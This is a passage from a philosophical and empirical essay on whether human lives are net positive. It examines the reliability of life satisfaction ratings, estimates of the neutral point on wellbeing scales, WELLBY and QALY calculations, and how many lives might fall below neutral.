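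He also describes a study of 71 patients after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel into a bag. Over six months, patients whose colostomy was permanent became happier, while those who might have it reversed did not. Yet nobody concludes that surgeons should stop offering reversible colostomies. People who have adapted to a serious health problem often say they would still give up a great deal to be rid of it, so they still consider it a loss even though they no longer feel worse because of it.

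Krueger and colleagues concede that their approach leaves out meaning, though they suspect that a strong sense of fulfilment has pleasant effects that the approach would detect. They say the U-index captures much of what makes life miserable, even if it doesn't capture what makes life worthwhile, and that researchers could also ask people whether each use of their time was meaningful or a waste.

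That is a reasonable defence of the U-index as a measure of misery, but not as a measure of welfare on every theory. A hedonist can say that the camp was very bad for Loewenstein's father while it lasted and that any benefit came from the pride he took in it later. As Loewenstein acknowledges, his father may also have judged the experience as he did partly because he had forgotten most of the hungry days. On a desire theory or an objective list theory, however, the comradeship may have been good for him even on days when he felt nothing but hunger. Asking him each evening whether the day had been meaningful would have recorded that good, but not how much hunger it could outweigh.

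## Whether life satisfaction is evidence about a life's net value

Asking people to rate their lives as a whole seems to avoid the problem of weighing comradeship against hunger, because each person can decide how much every good and bad should count. Many surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. In the United Kingdom, the average answer was 7.5 in the year before the pandemic. It is tempting to conclude that most of these lives are net positive. The argument would be:

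1. People know how their own lives are going.
2. Their ratings express an overall judgement of their lives.
3. That judgement tracks how good the lives are for them.
4. So a high enough rating shows that a life is net positive.

### Whether people know how their lives are going

Nobody else felt Joan's pain or remembers as many of her days. *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility* (Marsh, 2014) quotes Velleman, who thinks the person living a life is usually the best judge of whether it is worth continuing. He adds that the judgement is partly self-fulfilling, because liking or disliking parts of our lives can make them good or bad for us.

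Benatar thinks people overrate their lives. In *No life is good*, an essay for Philosophy Press, he cites research showing that people remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, expect too much of the future, and mostly believe their lives are better than average. Marsh adds that most people don't properly adjust their expectations after bad news about their own risks. He also mentions that the Beatles' original drummer is apparently glad the band dropped him before it became famous.

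Benatar also appeals to adaptation. Some research suggests that people paralysed in accidents are about as happy a year later as they were before, and that most bad events stop affecting our mood within three months. If someone's rating of their life returns to its old level after they lose the use of their legs, it doesn't seem to reflect the loss. Benatar also argues that we judge our lives by comparing them with other people's, so we overlook hardships that everyone shares, such as tiredness, boredom and being too hot or cold.

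Landau (2021) replies in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives* that psychologists generally describe these illusions as mild, so a life that someone rates as excellent is probably at least good. But much of the research compares people's beliefs with facts that others can check, such as their chances of having a car accident. Nobody can check the net value of a life this way, so we don't know how large the bias is. Even a mild bias could matter. If Joan's scores were her own ratings and each was one point too high, correcting them would lower her total from +52 to −24, with the zero point at 5.

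Landau also points out that many people don't adapt fully, and that adaptation and comparison can push ratings in opposite directions. Someone who becomes paralysed is worse off than most other people, so if comparison mattered as much as Benatar thinks, their rating of their life should stay low. Marsh adds that we get used to good things too, which could make us underrate them.

A more important reply is that adaptation may improve a life as well as its rating. Suppose that in the fifth year of her illness Joan dwells on it less, has made friends at the clinic and has taken up painting. If she rates her life higher than she did in the first year, she may be right. A hedonist has to agree if she feels better, whatever she has lost. Landau expects Benatar to answer that a good life must actually be good as well as seem good. Marsh also observes that few of us are comfortable with the idea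 of a happy slave. But this answer holds only if some losses are bad for people who no longer suffer from them. Adaptation is therefore much better evidence that people misjudge their lives on an objective-list theory than on hedonism.

We may not even know how we feel. Marsh describes the philosopher Dan Haybron's argument that anxiety and similar moods can strongly affect our experience without our noticing them. Haybron cites a study in which the average participant felt negative emotions more than a third of the time, and asks how happy such a person can be. If he is right, unnoticed moods are also a problem for experience sampling, but a smaller one, because people asked at random moments have to stop and consider how they feel.

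Benatar accepts that overrating our lives doesn't make them bad. Marsh compares the belief that one's life is good to the belief that one isn't living in a computer simulation. We would hold the second belief even if it were false. This doesn't show that it is false, but it makes our holding it poor evidence that it is true. Suppose 90% of people with net positive lives would rate them 7 or higher, but so would 60% of people with net negative lives. If we thought a stranger's life was equally likely to be either, a rating of 7 or higher should make us only 60% confident that it is net positive.

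To show that lives are bad, Benatar needs an argument that doesn't depend on bias. He argues that even the best-educated people are much closer to knowing nothing than knowing everything. Landau replies that by this standard Warren Buffett is poor, because he is much closer to owning nothing than owning everything. Benatar also argues that most of our desires go unfulfilled, since billions of people want to be richer, cleverer or better looking. Marsh answers with an equally long list of desires that people fulfil every day, such as talking to friends and enjoying music. He suspects that many lives are either too hard to assess or too mixed to call good or bad. That seems a more reasonable response to the evidence of bias than Benatar's confidence that all lives are bad.

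### How people choose a number

A rating could misrepresent a life even if the person knew exactly how it was going. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* reports interviews with 100 UK residents about how they use life satisfaction scales. In an earlier account, *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (2024), Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues describe the interviews, which lasted 30 to 60 minutes each. People rated their lives, then described what they had considered, what would move them up or down a point, and what a 0 or a 10 would be like. The researchers wanted a varied sample rather than a representative one, so their percentages may not hold for the country as a whole.

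Most people gave coherent reasons, and those who were doing better generally gave higher numbers. But only 12% had considered their whole life, while 38% were thinking of their life at present and most of the others of a period from a few days to a few years. Older people were more likely to consider their whole life, and some said they would give a lower number for life right now. A 7 could therefore describe someone's lifetime welfare or only how the last few months have gone.

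Many people would not rate their life satisfaction above 8. One said that 8 was right but couldn't think of anything that would make life better. Fabian and colleagues believe that people who answer 8 often think as highly of their lives as people who answer 10, but grade more strictly. This is their impression from conversations, but it fits what people said about wanting to leave a gap at the top of the scale.

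One woman with severe long COVID rated her life 7, because she could again work part time and walk her dog for 20 minutes. Before the pandemic, when she regularly ran half marathons, she would have said 7 or 8. She called the two scales "totally different" and said her life had been much more satisfying before. In *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, Fabian (2021) calls this scale norming, which means answering the same question on qualitatively different scales at different times.

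In survey data, her answers would look like adaptation, but she still knew how much worse her life had become. If such cases are common, some of the evidence that people adapt to misfortune is evidence about how they use numbers, and people may know their own lives better than Benatar thinks. But Fabian and colleagues met very few people who had recently had a major shock, so they can't say how common this is.

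They were surprised by how little mood seemed to matter. Some participants who had had a close relative taken to hospital less than a week before the interview said that this wasn't influencing their answer. But people may not notice such an influence, and several participants did choose a number mainly by checking how they felt. Marsh mentions that even the weather may affect how people see their whole lives. In a large survey, one person's rainy day may offset another's sunny one, but this doesn't help us judge a single life from a single answer.

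Earlier questions in a survey also affect people's ratings. Fabian and colleagues cite work by Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone, who found that people gave lower ratings after answering questions about politics. Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, add that changes in wording or in the order of the answer options can lead randomly assigned groups to give substantially different answers.

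People may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that their lives are bad. Unlike the weather, this would raise most of the ratings it affects, so a larger sample would not remove the error. The reluctance to go above 8 lowers ratings, but it affects people with very good lives, while embarrassment is more likely to affect people whose lives might be net negative.

### Satisfied with what?

Haybron argues that people can be satisfied with a life that feels bad, or dissatisfied with one that feels good, because satisfaction depends on their standards as well as on how they are doing. Marsh borrows Haybron's example of someone who rates her life 6 out of 7 and then becomes seriously ill. Her welfare may fall while her new outlook makes her more satisfied. Unlike the woman with long COVID, she really does think better of her life.

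The interviews include cases where life satisfaction might overstate or understate a life's net value. One participant with a chronic illness thought that "there's always people worse off". Such gratitude may be admirable and may make the illness easier to bear, but a person can be grateful for a life that contains more bad than good. Another participant, a man of 30 who earned more than the average salary, rated his life 5, partly because he had moved back in with his parents, though his days may have been pleasant.

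On average, people who are more satisfied with their lives also feel better, as was true of the working women in Texas. But even the women there who were not at all satisfied with their lives spent slightly more than half of their time in a state that wasn't unpleasant. Someone can be dissatisfied with a good life without thinking that its bads outweigh its goods, because they had hoped for an even better one.

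What we can infer from a rating also depends on the theory of welfare. Suppose Joan, at 65, rates her life 6 out of 10.

For a hedonist, the 6 is indirect evidence of how Joan feels. It is useful if people who answer 6 tend to have more pleasure than pain. But if reports Joan made throughout the day suggest otherwise, a hedonist should generally trust those reports more. Replication Index's *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* argues that researchers should keep the two kinds of measure separate, because satisfaction ratings let people apply their own criteria, whereas measures of positive and negative feelings are based on hedonism.

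A desire theorist can read the 6 more directly. Samuelsson and colleagues think life satisfaction fits best with desire theories that consider only what people want for their lives as a whole. On such a theory, a 6 is evidence that Joan's life matches her wishes moderately well. But she can judge only by what she knows, and she might have given a lower number if she had learned about the lost test result.

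If welfare simply is life satisfaction, Joan's 6 is a report of her welfare itself. It could be wrong if she was insincere or chose the number carelessly, but not because she felt worse than she realised. This would make the third premise of the argument true by definition. But *Life satisfaction and its discontents* objects that people could then have the best possible lives just by deciding that their lives were going well, and that a dog, which can't judge its life as a whole, would have no welfare, so setting it on fire would not be bad for it. These seem good reasons to treat satisfaction as evidence of welfare, or as one part of it, rather than as the whole.

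### Equal steps

Researchers who calculate with ratings usually assume that they are linear, meaning that all the steps on the scale are equally large. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that without such an assumption, we often can't tell which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose each group has two people. In the first, both rate their lives 6, and in the second, one rates theirs 3 and the other 8. The averages are 6 and 5.5, so the first group seems happier. But if each step above 6 is three times as large as each step below it, the 8 is worth 12, and the second group's average rises to 7.5. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) explain in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* that Bond and Lang showed some stretching of the scale could reverse virtually any published finding of this kind.

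Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied by working out when a reversal is possible. If, for each score on the scale, a larger share of one group reaches that score or higher, stretching the scale cannot make the other group's average higher. In the example, more of the first group reach 4, 5 and 6, but more of the second reach 7 and 8, so which average is higher depends on the size of the steps between scores. Kaiser and Vendrik also found that reversing results usually requires a very uneven scale, which they thought improbable.

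Some evidence suggests that people space the numbers on a rating scale roughly evenly. Andrew Oswald found that people's ratings of their own height rise roughly in line with their measured height. Kaiser and Oswald found an almost linear relationship between people's satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health and their likelihood of quitting. Michael Plant reviewed the limited evidence in 2020 and tentatively concluded that we can treat wellbeing scales as linear and comparable between people. But people may not rate satisfaction the way they rate height, and the quitting result is evidence of equal steps only if equal losses of satisfaction raise the likelihood of quitting by the same amount.

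Kaiser and Lepinteur measured the spacing more directly. They asked 1,127 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to rate their lives, then to place the numbers 0 to 10 along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (all steps equal) to 1 (a single step covering the whole line). Among the 883 people who passed attention and comprehension checks, the average score was 0.17 after adjustments. Other methods mostly gave scores between 0.12 and 0.17. In one of these, the researchers told some people to treat the scale as linear and compared their answers with everyone else's.

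About 36% of people in the main survey said they had meant the steps on the scale to be equal, but people in the interviews rarely described their own use of the scale as linear. The two findings are compatible if most people depart from equal steps but few depart far.

The researchers then re-analysed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. They could reverse the direction of about 60% of the estimates if they allowed any amount of stretching, and about 25% if they allowed no more unevenness than people typically showed. Within that narrower range, almost none of the papers' main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level reversed. This is a strong answer to Bond and Lang on questions such as whether unemployment makes people less satisfied. But estimates of the relative sizes of effects, such as how much extra income would make up for being unemployed, varied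 substantially even with plausible spacing.

A net judgement is more like the second kind of question, because it depends on how far the good years are above zero compared with how far the bad years are below it. A scale whose five lower steps are each three times as large as its five upper steps would score about 0.17, the average in the survey. If Joan's ratings were on that scale and 5 meant zero, her 76 steps above zero would be worth 38 units and her 24 steps below it 36, for a total of only +2. If the upper steps were three times as large instead, her total would be +102. So whether her life was net positive could depend on an amount of unevenness that hardly casts doubt on the main findings about unemployment.

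### Whether your 6 is the same as mine

Comparability is the assumption that the same number stands for the same level of welfare, whoever gives it and whenever. Scale norming violates this assumption within one life. It may also fail between people, because some may grade more strictly, such as those who never go above 8. Fabian and colleagues cite a finding that Japanese respondents on average regard about 8.3 as the ideal score, whereas British respondents regard 10 as ideal.

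Researchers try to detect such differences with vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people whose lives all respondents rate. If French respondents give the same fictional person lower scores than Danish respondents, the French are probably stricter, and researchers can correct for this in their ratings of their own lives. Samuelsson and colleagues report that such studies generally find differences too small to reverse the direction of an effect. But the method assumes that everyone imagines the fictional person's life in the same way, and a brief description leaves out many details.

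*Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares questions about life satisfaction with the Cantril ladder, which asks people to place their lives between the worst and best possible. Using three large international surveys, it finds that the two questions rank countries differently and that no simple explanation accounts for the differences. Since a country's rank can depend on which of two similar questions people are asked, we should also be wary of small differences between countries.

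Random differences in how people use the scale tend to cancel out in large groups, but not when we ask about Joan alone. If she was a strict grader, her 6 might describe a better life than her neighbour's 7, and we couldn't tell this from any amount of data about other people unless we also knew how she chose her number.

### Comparisons and the sign of a life

Benatar's worry about bias matters much more for net judgements than for most research on life satisfaction. If everyone rated their life two points too high, unemployment would still lower satisfaction by the same amount, and people with higher ratings would still be better off than people with lower ones. But anyone whose true score was just below neutral would appear to have a net positive life. The table shows how this error differs from the others, assuming we know which score is neutral.

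| Problem with the ratings | Which of two people is better off | Size of a change | Whether a life is net positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates two points too high | Still correct | Still correct | Can be wrong |
| Everyone uses the same uneven steps | Still correct | Can be wrong | Can be wrong when we add up several years |
| Some people are stricter graders | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
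| People's scales change over time | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |

Evidence that life satisfaction ratings predict behaviour or fall after misfortunes therefore can't show whether the ratings are too high overall. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too warm would still show that January is colder than July, but it could read above freezing during a frost.

Ratings far from the neutral score are more useful. If someone answers 9 every year, and their reports during the day are also mostly good, their life could be net negative only if their answers had a very large bias or the neutral score were very high. Joan's 6 would be much weaker evidence on its own. She might have been thinking only of the past year, and an error of a point or two could make us wrong about whether her life is net positive or net negative.

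## Where a life satisfaction score becomes neutral

Joan's 6 could mean her life is net positive or net negative, depending on which score represents zero welfare. Survey questions usually label only the ends of the scale, for example as "extremely dissatisfied" and "extremely satisfied", so people can choose a number without considering whether it means their life is good or bad for them. Researchers therefore have to estimate the neutral point, and their estimates range from below 1 to above 6.

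### Zero, five or something in between

Richard Layard and colleagues set the neutral point at 0 in 2020, as the Happier Lives Institute notes. With this choice, saving someone's life can never make that person worse off. But *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) points out that even a life of constant agony could then never count as bad, because the scale has no answers below 0. A defender could say that net negative lives exist but the scale can't show them. In that case, an answer of 0 would cover both a neutral life and the worst life imaginable.

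The middle of the scale seems a more principled neutral point. Someone at 5 is presumably neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, so if welfare is life satisfaction, their welfare is zero. A hedonist can say the same about a happiness scale whose middle means neither happy nor unhappy. The usual objection is that a great many people rate their lives below 5, and a neutral point of 5 implies that living longer would be bad for them. Most people find that hard to accept, but the objection is weak if we are trying to find out how many lives are net negative, because we would be choosing the neutral point to fit our assumption that few are. A better objection is that people at 4 may be dissatisfied only because they had hoped for more.

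A number between 0 and 5 avoids both extremes, but Dupret and Plant find no theoretical reason to choose a particular one. They suggest that the neutral point may depend on the measure and the theory of welfare. For a hedonist, the neutral score is the one people give when their pleasure and pain cancel out, which could be as low as 2. That would fit the Texas survey, where even the least satisfied women had a U-index of only 49%. If welfare is life satisfaction, people may be entitled to decide for themselves which score is neutral. An average of their answers would then describe where people tend to put the neutral point, and someone who put it elsewhere would not be mistaken.

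### Eight estimates

Dupret and Plant collected eight estimates from surveys. Some surveys used a scale from 0 to 100, which they converted.

| Question | Sample | Average neutral score |
|---|---|---|
| At what point on a ladder from 0 to 10 is life worse than dying? | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| At what life satisfaction would life stop being worth living? | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Time trade-offs, a method from health economics | 75, UK | 2.00 |
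| Comparisons of policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| At what level would you prefer being alive to being dead? | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Comparisons of policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| Where is the balance between satisfied and dissatisfied? | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| What level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year? | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

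The low estimates all come from questions about death, non-existence or whether life is worth living, and they average 1.87. The estimates from questions about balance and acceptability average 5.68. The mean of all eight estimates of the neutral point is 2.82, which falls in the wide gap between the two groups.

Weighting the estimates by sample size gives an average of 2.58, but about 88% of the weight comes from one unpublished survey by Jamison and colleagues, whose 1,800 respondents are counted twice, once for each question. Without that survey, the weighted average would be 3.41. *Experimental online surveys on normative preferences and judgements, and perceptions about wellbeing* seems to be the registration of the same project. It describes such preferences as idiosyncratic and not necessarily having an objectively right answer.

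Two of the estimates come from unpublished pilot studies by Rethink Priorities, which used the same scale for both questions. People preferred being alive to being dead at scores of about 25 out of 100 and above, but they put the minimally acceptable level for an extra year of life at about 60. The groups were small and different people may have answered each question, but a gap this large probably comes from the wording. When asked what is "acceptable", people may think of the standard a decent life should meet, and a life can fall short of that standard and still contain more good than bad. The scale also combined pain, suffering and unhappiness at one end and pleasure and happiness at the other, so it is unclear what a score of 25 measures.

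If Joan's yearly scores were life satisfaction ratings, her average of about 5.7 would make her life net positive on every estimate except the highest. But the low estimates give an odd result for her eight years of illness, when she scored 2. With a neutral point of 1.26, each of those years made her life better by 0.74 units, although she was in pain on most days. That could be right if her ratings also reflected everything good that happened in those years. We would equally expect this result if people were reporting how bad things would have to get before they would rather die.

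### Dissatisfied, but with a life worth living

The 2023 pilot survey by Samuelsson and colleagues is especially useful because some of the same people answered both kinds of question. The 128 participants, recruited online in the United Kingdom, rated their own lives 6.40 on average.

All 128 respondents were asked, either first or last, to imagine being exactly as satisfied as dissatisfied with their life overall, and to say where that would put them on the scale. Almost 70% chose 5, and the average was 5.30. The answers varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.08.

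Of these participants, 79 also said at what level of life satisfaction their life would stop being worth living for them, leaving aside any effects on other people. 48% chose 0 and 22% chose 1. The average was 1.26, with a standard deviation of 2.08. The other 49 participants answered a simpler version, in which they each saw one score from 0 to 5 and said whether a life that stayed at that score would be worth living. That group was too small to give detailed results.

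The Happier Lives Institute tentatively concludes that people would consider their lives not worth living only if they were very dissatisfied with them. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that welfare is life satisfaction and that it is good to go on living exactly when one's welfare is positive. On that view, it stops being good to go on living as soon as one is more dissatisfied than satisfied, even if only slightly.

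The report on the pilot gives several possible explanations. People may not believe that their welfare consists of life satisfaction. Someone who expects to enjoy their days despite being disappointed with their life could sensibly want to keep living at a score of 3. Others may have imagined a low score as temporary, or failed to set aside how their death would affect their families. Some may have felt it is wrong to call any life not worth living unless it is truly miserable. The answers to the other question may be unreliable too, because 5 looks like the correct answer to a question about balance.

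The many answers of 0 are also ambiguous. A person who thinks life stops being worth living at 0 would choose it, but so might someone who thinks life is always worth living. Participants could choose "other", but probably not everyone with the second view did. If some people's true threshold is below the bottom of the scale, 1.26 is too high as an average of what people believe.

The question is also hard to answer. In an earlier trial with 24 people, many put the neutral point so high that the researchers considered the answers nonsensical and simplified the survey. Some people may want to go on living at a score of 2 only because they fear death.

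### Trading years of life for health

The estimate of 2.00 comes from a time trade-off study by Peasgood and colleagues. Health economists use this method to value health states on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. If someone is indifferent between ten years with severe back pain and seven years in full health, a year with the back pain is worth 0.7. Multiplying the value of each state by the years spent in it gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs.

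Some people would rather die at once than live for ten years in a very bad state, so the interviewer asks them a different question. One common version offers a choice between immediate death and ten years of life that start in the bad state and end in full health. Suppose someone is indifferent when four bad years come before six healthy ones. If being dead is worth 0 and a healthy year is worth 1, then the value *v* of a bad year satisfies 4*v* + 6 = 0, so *v* is −1.5. Economists call a state with a negative value "worse than dead".

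To find a neutral point, researchers can put levels of life satisfaction in place of states of health and look for the level whose value is zero. This has an advantage over the pilot's question, because people have to give something up. But the method has well-known faults:

- Negative values have no lower limit. If half a bad year cancels out nine and a half healthy ones, the bad state is worth −19 a year. Economists often rescale the negative values so that they stop at −1, which is only a convention.
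- Values above and below zero come from different questions, so −0.5 may not be as far below being dead as 0.5 is above it.
- Some people refuse to give up any time at all, perhaps for religious reasons, and so appear to value a state they hate as highly as full health.
- People tend to care less about distant years. They therefore give up years at the end of life cheaply, which makes the state seem worse than they think it is.
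- A state that someone could bear for a month may be unbearable for ten years, so its value can depend on the length of time in the question.

What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* show that an average near 2 does not represent two groups of respondents in the study by Peasgood and colleagues. About half of the respondents implied that no position on the scale was worse than being dead. A significant minority implied that a life at 0 was infinitely bad, as someone would by refusing to spend any time there, however many healthy years they got in return. Interviews with ten further participants revealed that some had misunderstood the question.

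The disagreement may be about values as well as method. In an online discussion of the pilot, a reader with a chronic illness rejected the idea of any score below which someone should not live. Someone replying on behalf of Samuelsson and colleagues said that people disagree about this, since others think a life of unrelenting suffering can be worse than death. Health economists' common measures also differ on this, as QALYs allow for states worse than dead and disability-adjusted life years do not.

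### How the neutral point changes the value of a life saved

The UK Treasury's wellbeing guidance, a supplement to the Green Book, the manual officials use to appraise public spending, cites a neutral point of 2 from the study by Peasgood and colleagues. Dupret and Plant advise people to stop relying on this figure because the study is unpublished and unavailable, had only about 75 participants, and used time trade-offs instead of asking directly about a wellbeing scale.

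The Treasury's method uses the neutral point to convert the value of a QALY into the value of a WELLBY, which is a gain of one point on a 0 to 10 wellbeing scale for one person for one year. Suppose a year in full health corresponds to a score of 8 and is worth £60,000. With a neutral point of 2, that year contains 6 WELLBYs worth £10,000 each. Raising the neutral point to 5 would reduce this to 3 WELLBYs worth £20,000 each, doubling the value of any programme that raises people's satisfaction, even if it saves no lives.

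Researchers also need the neutral point to count how many WELLBYs a life-saving programme produces. In the formula that Dupret and Plant give, *W*ₜ is the person's score in year *t*, *N* is the neutral point, and *δ* is a yearly discount for uncertainty about the future. *G* is the grief that one other person avoids, and *n* is the number of such people:

WELLBYs gained = Σ (*W*ₜ − *N*)(1 − *δ*)ᵗ + *G* × *n*

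The sum covers the years of life gained. Ignoring the discount and the grief, thirty more years at a score of 7 are worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 if it is 2. The lower neutral point makes the programme look two and a half times as valuable, although the person's life is the same.

For someone who would live those thirty years at a score of 4, the extra years are worth +60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 2 and −30 if it is 5, so the choice of neutral point changes the sign of their value as well as its size. Dupret and Plant recommend that researchers show how their results change with different neutral points. This is sensible when comparing charities, and even more so when judging whether a life is net positive.

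### Asking directly about happiness and suffering

Another approach is to ask people whether their lives contain more happiness or more suffering, without using a numerical scale. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, 40% of Americans in one survey said more happiness, 16% said more suffering, and 44% said the two were even. Nine percent wished they had never been born. A survey in India found similar figures.

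Concluding that 16% of American lives are net negative assumes an exchange rate of 1. If people who answered "even" meant equal amounts, any higher rate makes their lives net negative too, which brings the share to at least 60%. But most of the 44% who answered "even" probably didn't mean anything so exact. The middle answer is an easy way to say that life has been mixed, or that the question is too hard.

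If the same people answered both questions, at least 7% of them thought their lives contained more suffering than happiness and still did not wish they had never been born. They may value things other than happiness, expect their lives to improve, or have thought of the people who would have missed them.

Surveys that ask only whether people are happy give a less consistent picture. In a 2024 survey by Gallup International, 58% of Americans felt happy or very happy and 17% felt unhappy or very unhappy. In India, 31% felt happy and 34% felt unhappy. Yet Ipsos' *Global attitudes to happiness and quality of life* puts India and the Netherlands at the top of 30 countries. Across those countries, 71% of people said they were happy and 29% unhappy, which leaves nobody in the middle, whereas 30% of the Indians in the Gallup International survey chose "neither". Differences in who took part may matter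 even more than the answer options. We can't use such surveys to estimate, even to within a few tens of percentage points, how many Indians have more happiness than suffering.

Questions about the previous day seem easier to answer, but researchers have to combine the answers. What We Owe The Future's notes describe an analysis by Ed Diener and colleagues in which 74% of people had felt more positive than negative feelings "yesterday", and 18% had felt more negative than positive ones. The researchers took the share of yes answers to two positive questions, about enjoyment and about smiling or laughing, and subtracted the share of yes answers to four negative ones, about worry, sadness, depression and anger. Someone who laughed once and was deeply depressed for the rest of the day would score one half for positive feelings and one quarter for negative ones, so the analysis would count their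 day as more positive than negative.

### How many lives fall below neutral

MacAskill tentatively suggested that roughly 10% of people have lives with below-neutral welfare. He relied partly on data from the 2017 World Happiness Report, in which about 5% of the world's population rated their lives 0 or 1 and another 5% rated them 2. If 2 is the neutral point, about 5% of people are below it and 5% are at it. He also considered the study in which people could skip experiences, and the direct surveys.

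*Global life satisfaction distribution* (Grilo, 2022) estimated how life satisfaction is distributed across 142 countries with 95% of the world's population. The data, from 2019 to 2021, came from the 2022 World Happiness Report. Grilo assumed that the scores in each country follow a bell curve cut off at 0 and 10, and chose a neutral point of 0.949 by combining the figures from Africa and Britain. On these assumptions, 6.37% of people were below neutral.

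We can test other neutral points on the same distribution by interpolating between the deciles that Grilo reports. The last two columns add up how far people are above or below neutral.

| Neutral point | Share of people below it | Points above neutral, per 100 people | Points below neutral, per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 15% | About 330 | About 14 |
| 5 | About 47% | About 119 | About 104 |

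Across Dupret and Plant's estimates, the share of people below the neutral point ranges from about 4%, if the neutral point is 0.56, to about 60%, if it is 6.05. The choice of question therefore affects the share far more than any likely error in the ratings of the world's population.

Grilo's distribution probably gives too many people low scores. It puts about 19% of people below 2.5, whereas only about 10% answered 0, 1 or 2 in the earlier data. When estimating how much scores vary within each country, Grilo also divided by 0.95 where the standard formula has 1.96, which on its own would make the spread about twice as large as it should be. The count of actual answers is therefore more reliable than the table's 15% for a neutral point of 2. The share below 5 depends much less on the shape of the curve, because 5 is close to the average score of 5.14.

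*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* argues that the world's total becomes negative if we give suffering the extra weight that participants gave it in the survey by Caviola and colleagues. The table shows that this depends heavily on the neutral point. With 5 as neutral, the total turns negative if a point below neutral counts for more than about 1.14 times as much as a point above it, so the participants' rate of 1.5 is enough. With 2 as neutral, it would have to count for more than twenty times as much. It is also doubtful that the participants' rate applies here, because each person's rating already reflects how they weigh their own pleasures and pains. Giving extra weight to people below neutral is closer to a view about how much the worst-off matter than to an exchange rate between pleasure and pain within a life.

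All these shares describe people at the time of a survey, and a person can be below neutral for years without having a net negative life. Suppose everyone spends ten years at a score of 1 and sixty years at 6. If people go through their bad decades at different times, a survey would find one person in seven at 1, but every life would be net positive, with a total of +230 if 2 is neutral and +20 if 5 is. A single survey would give the same result if one person in seven stayed at 1 for life and everyone else stayed at 6.
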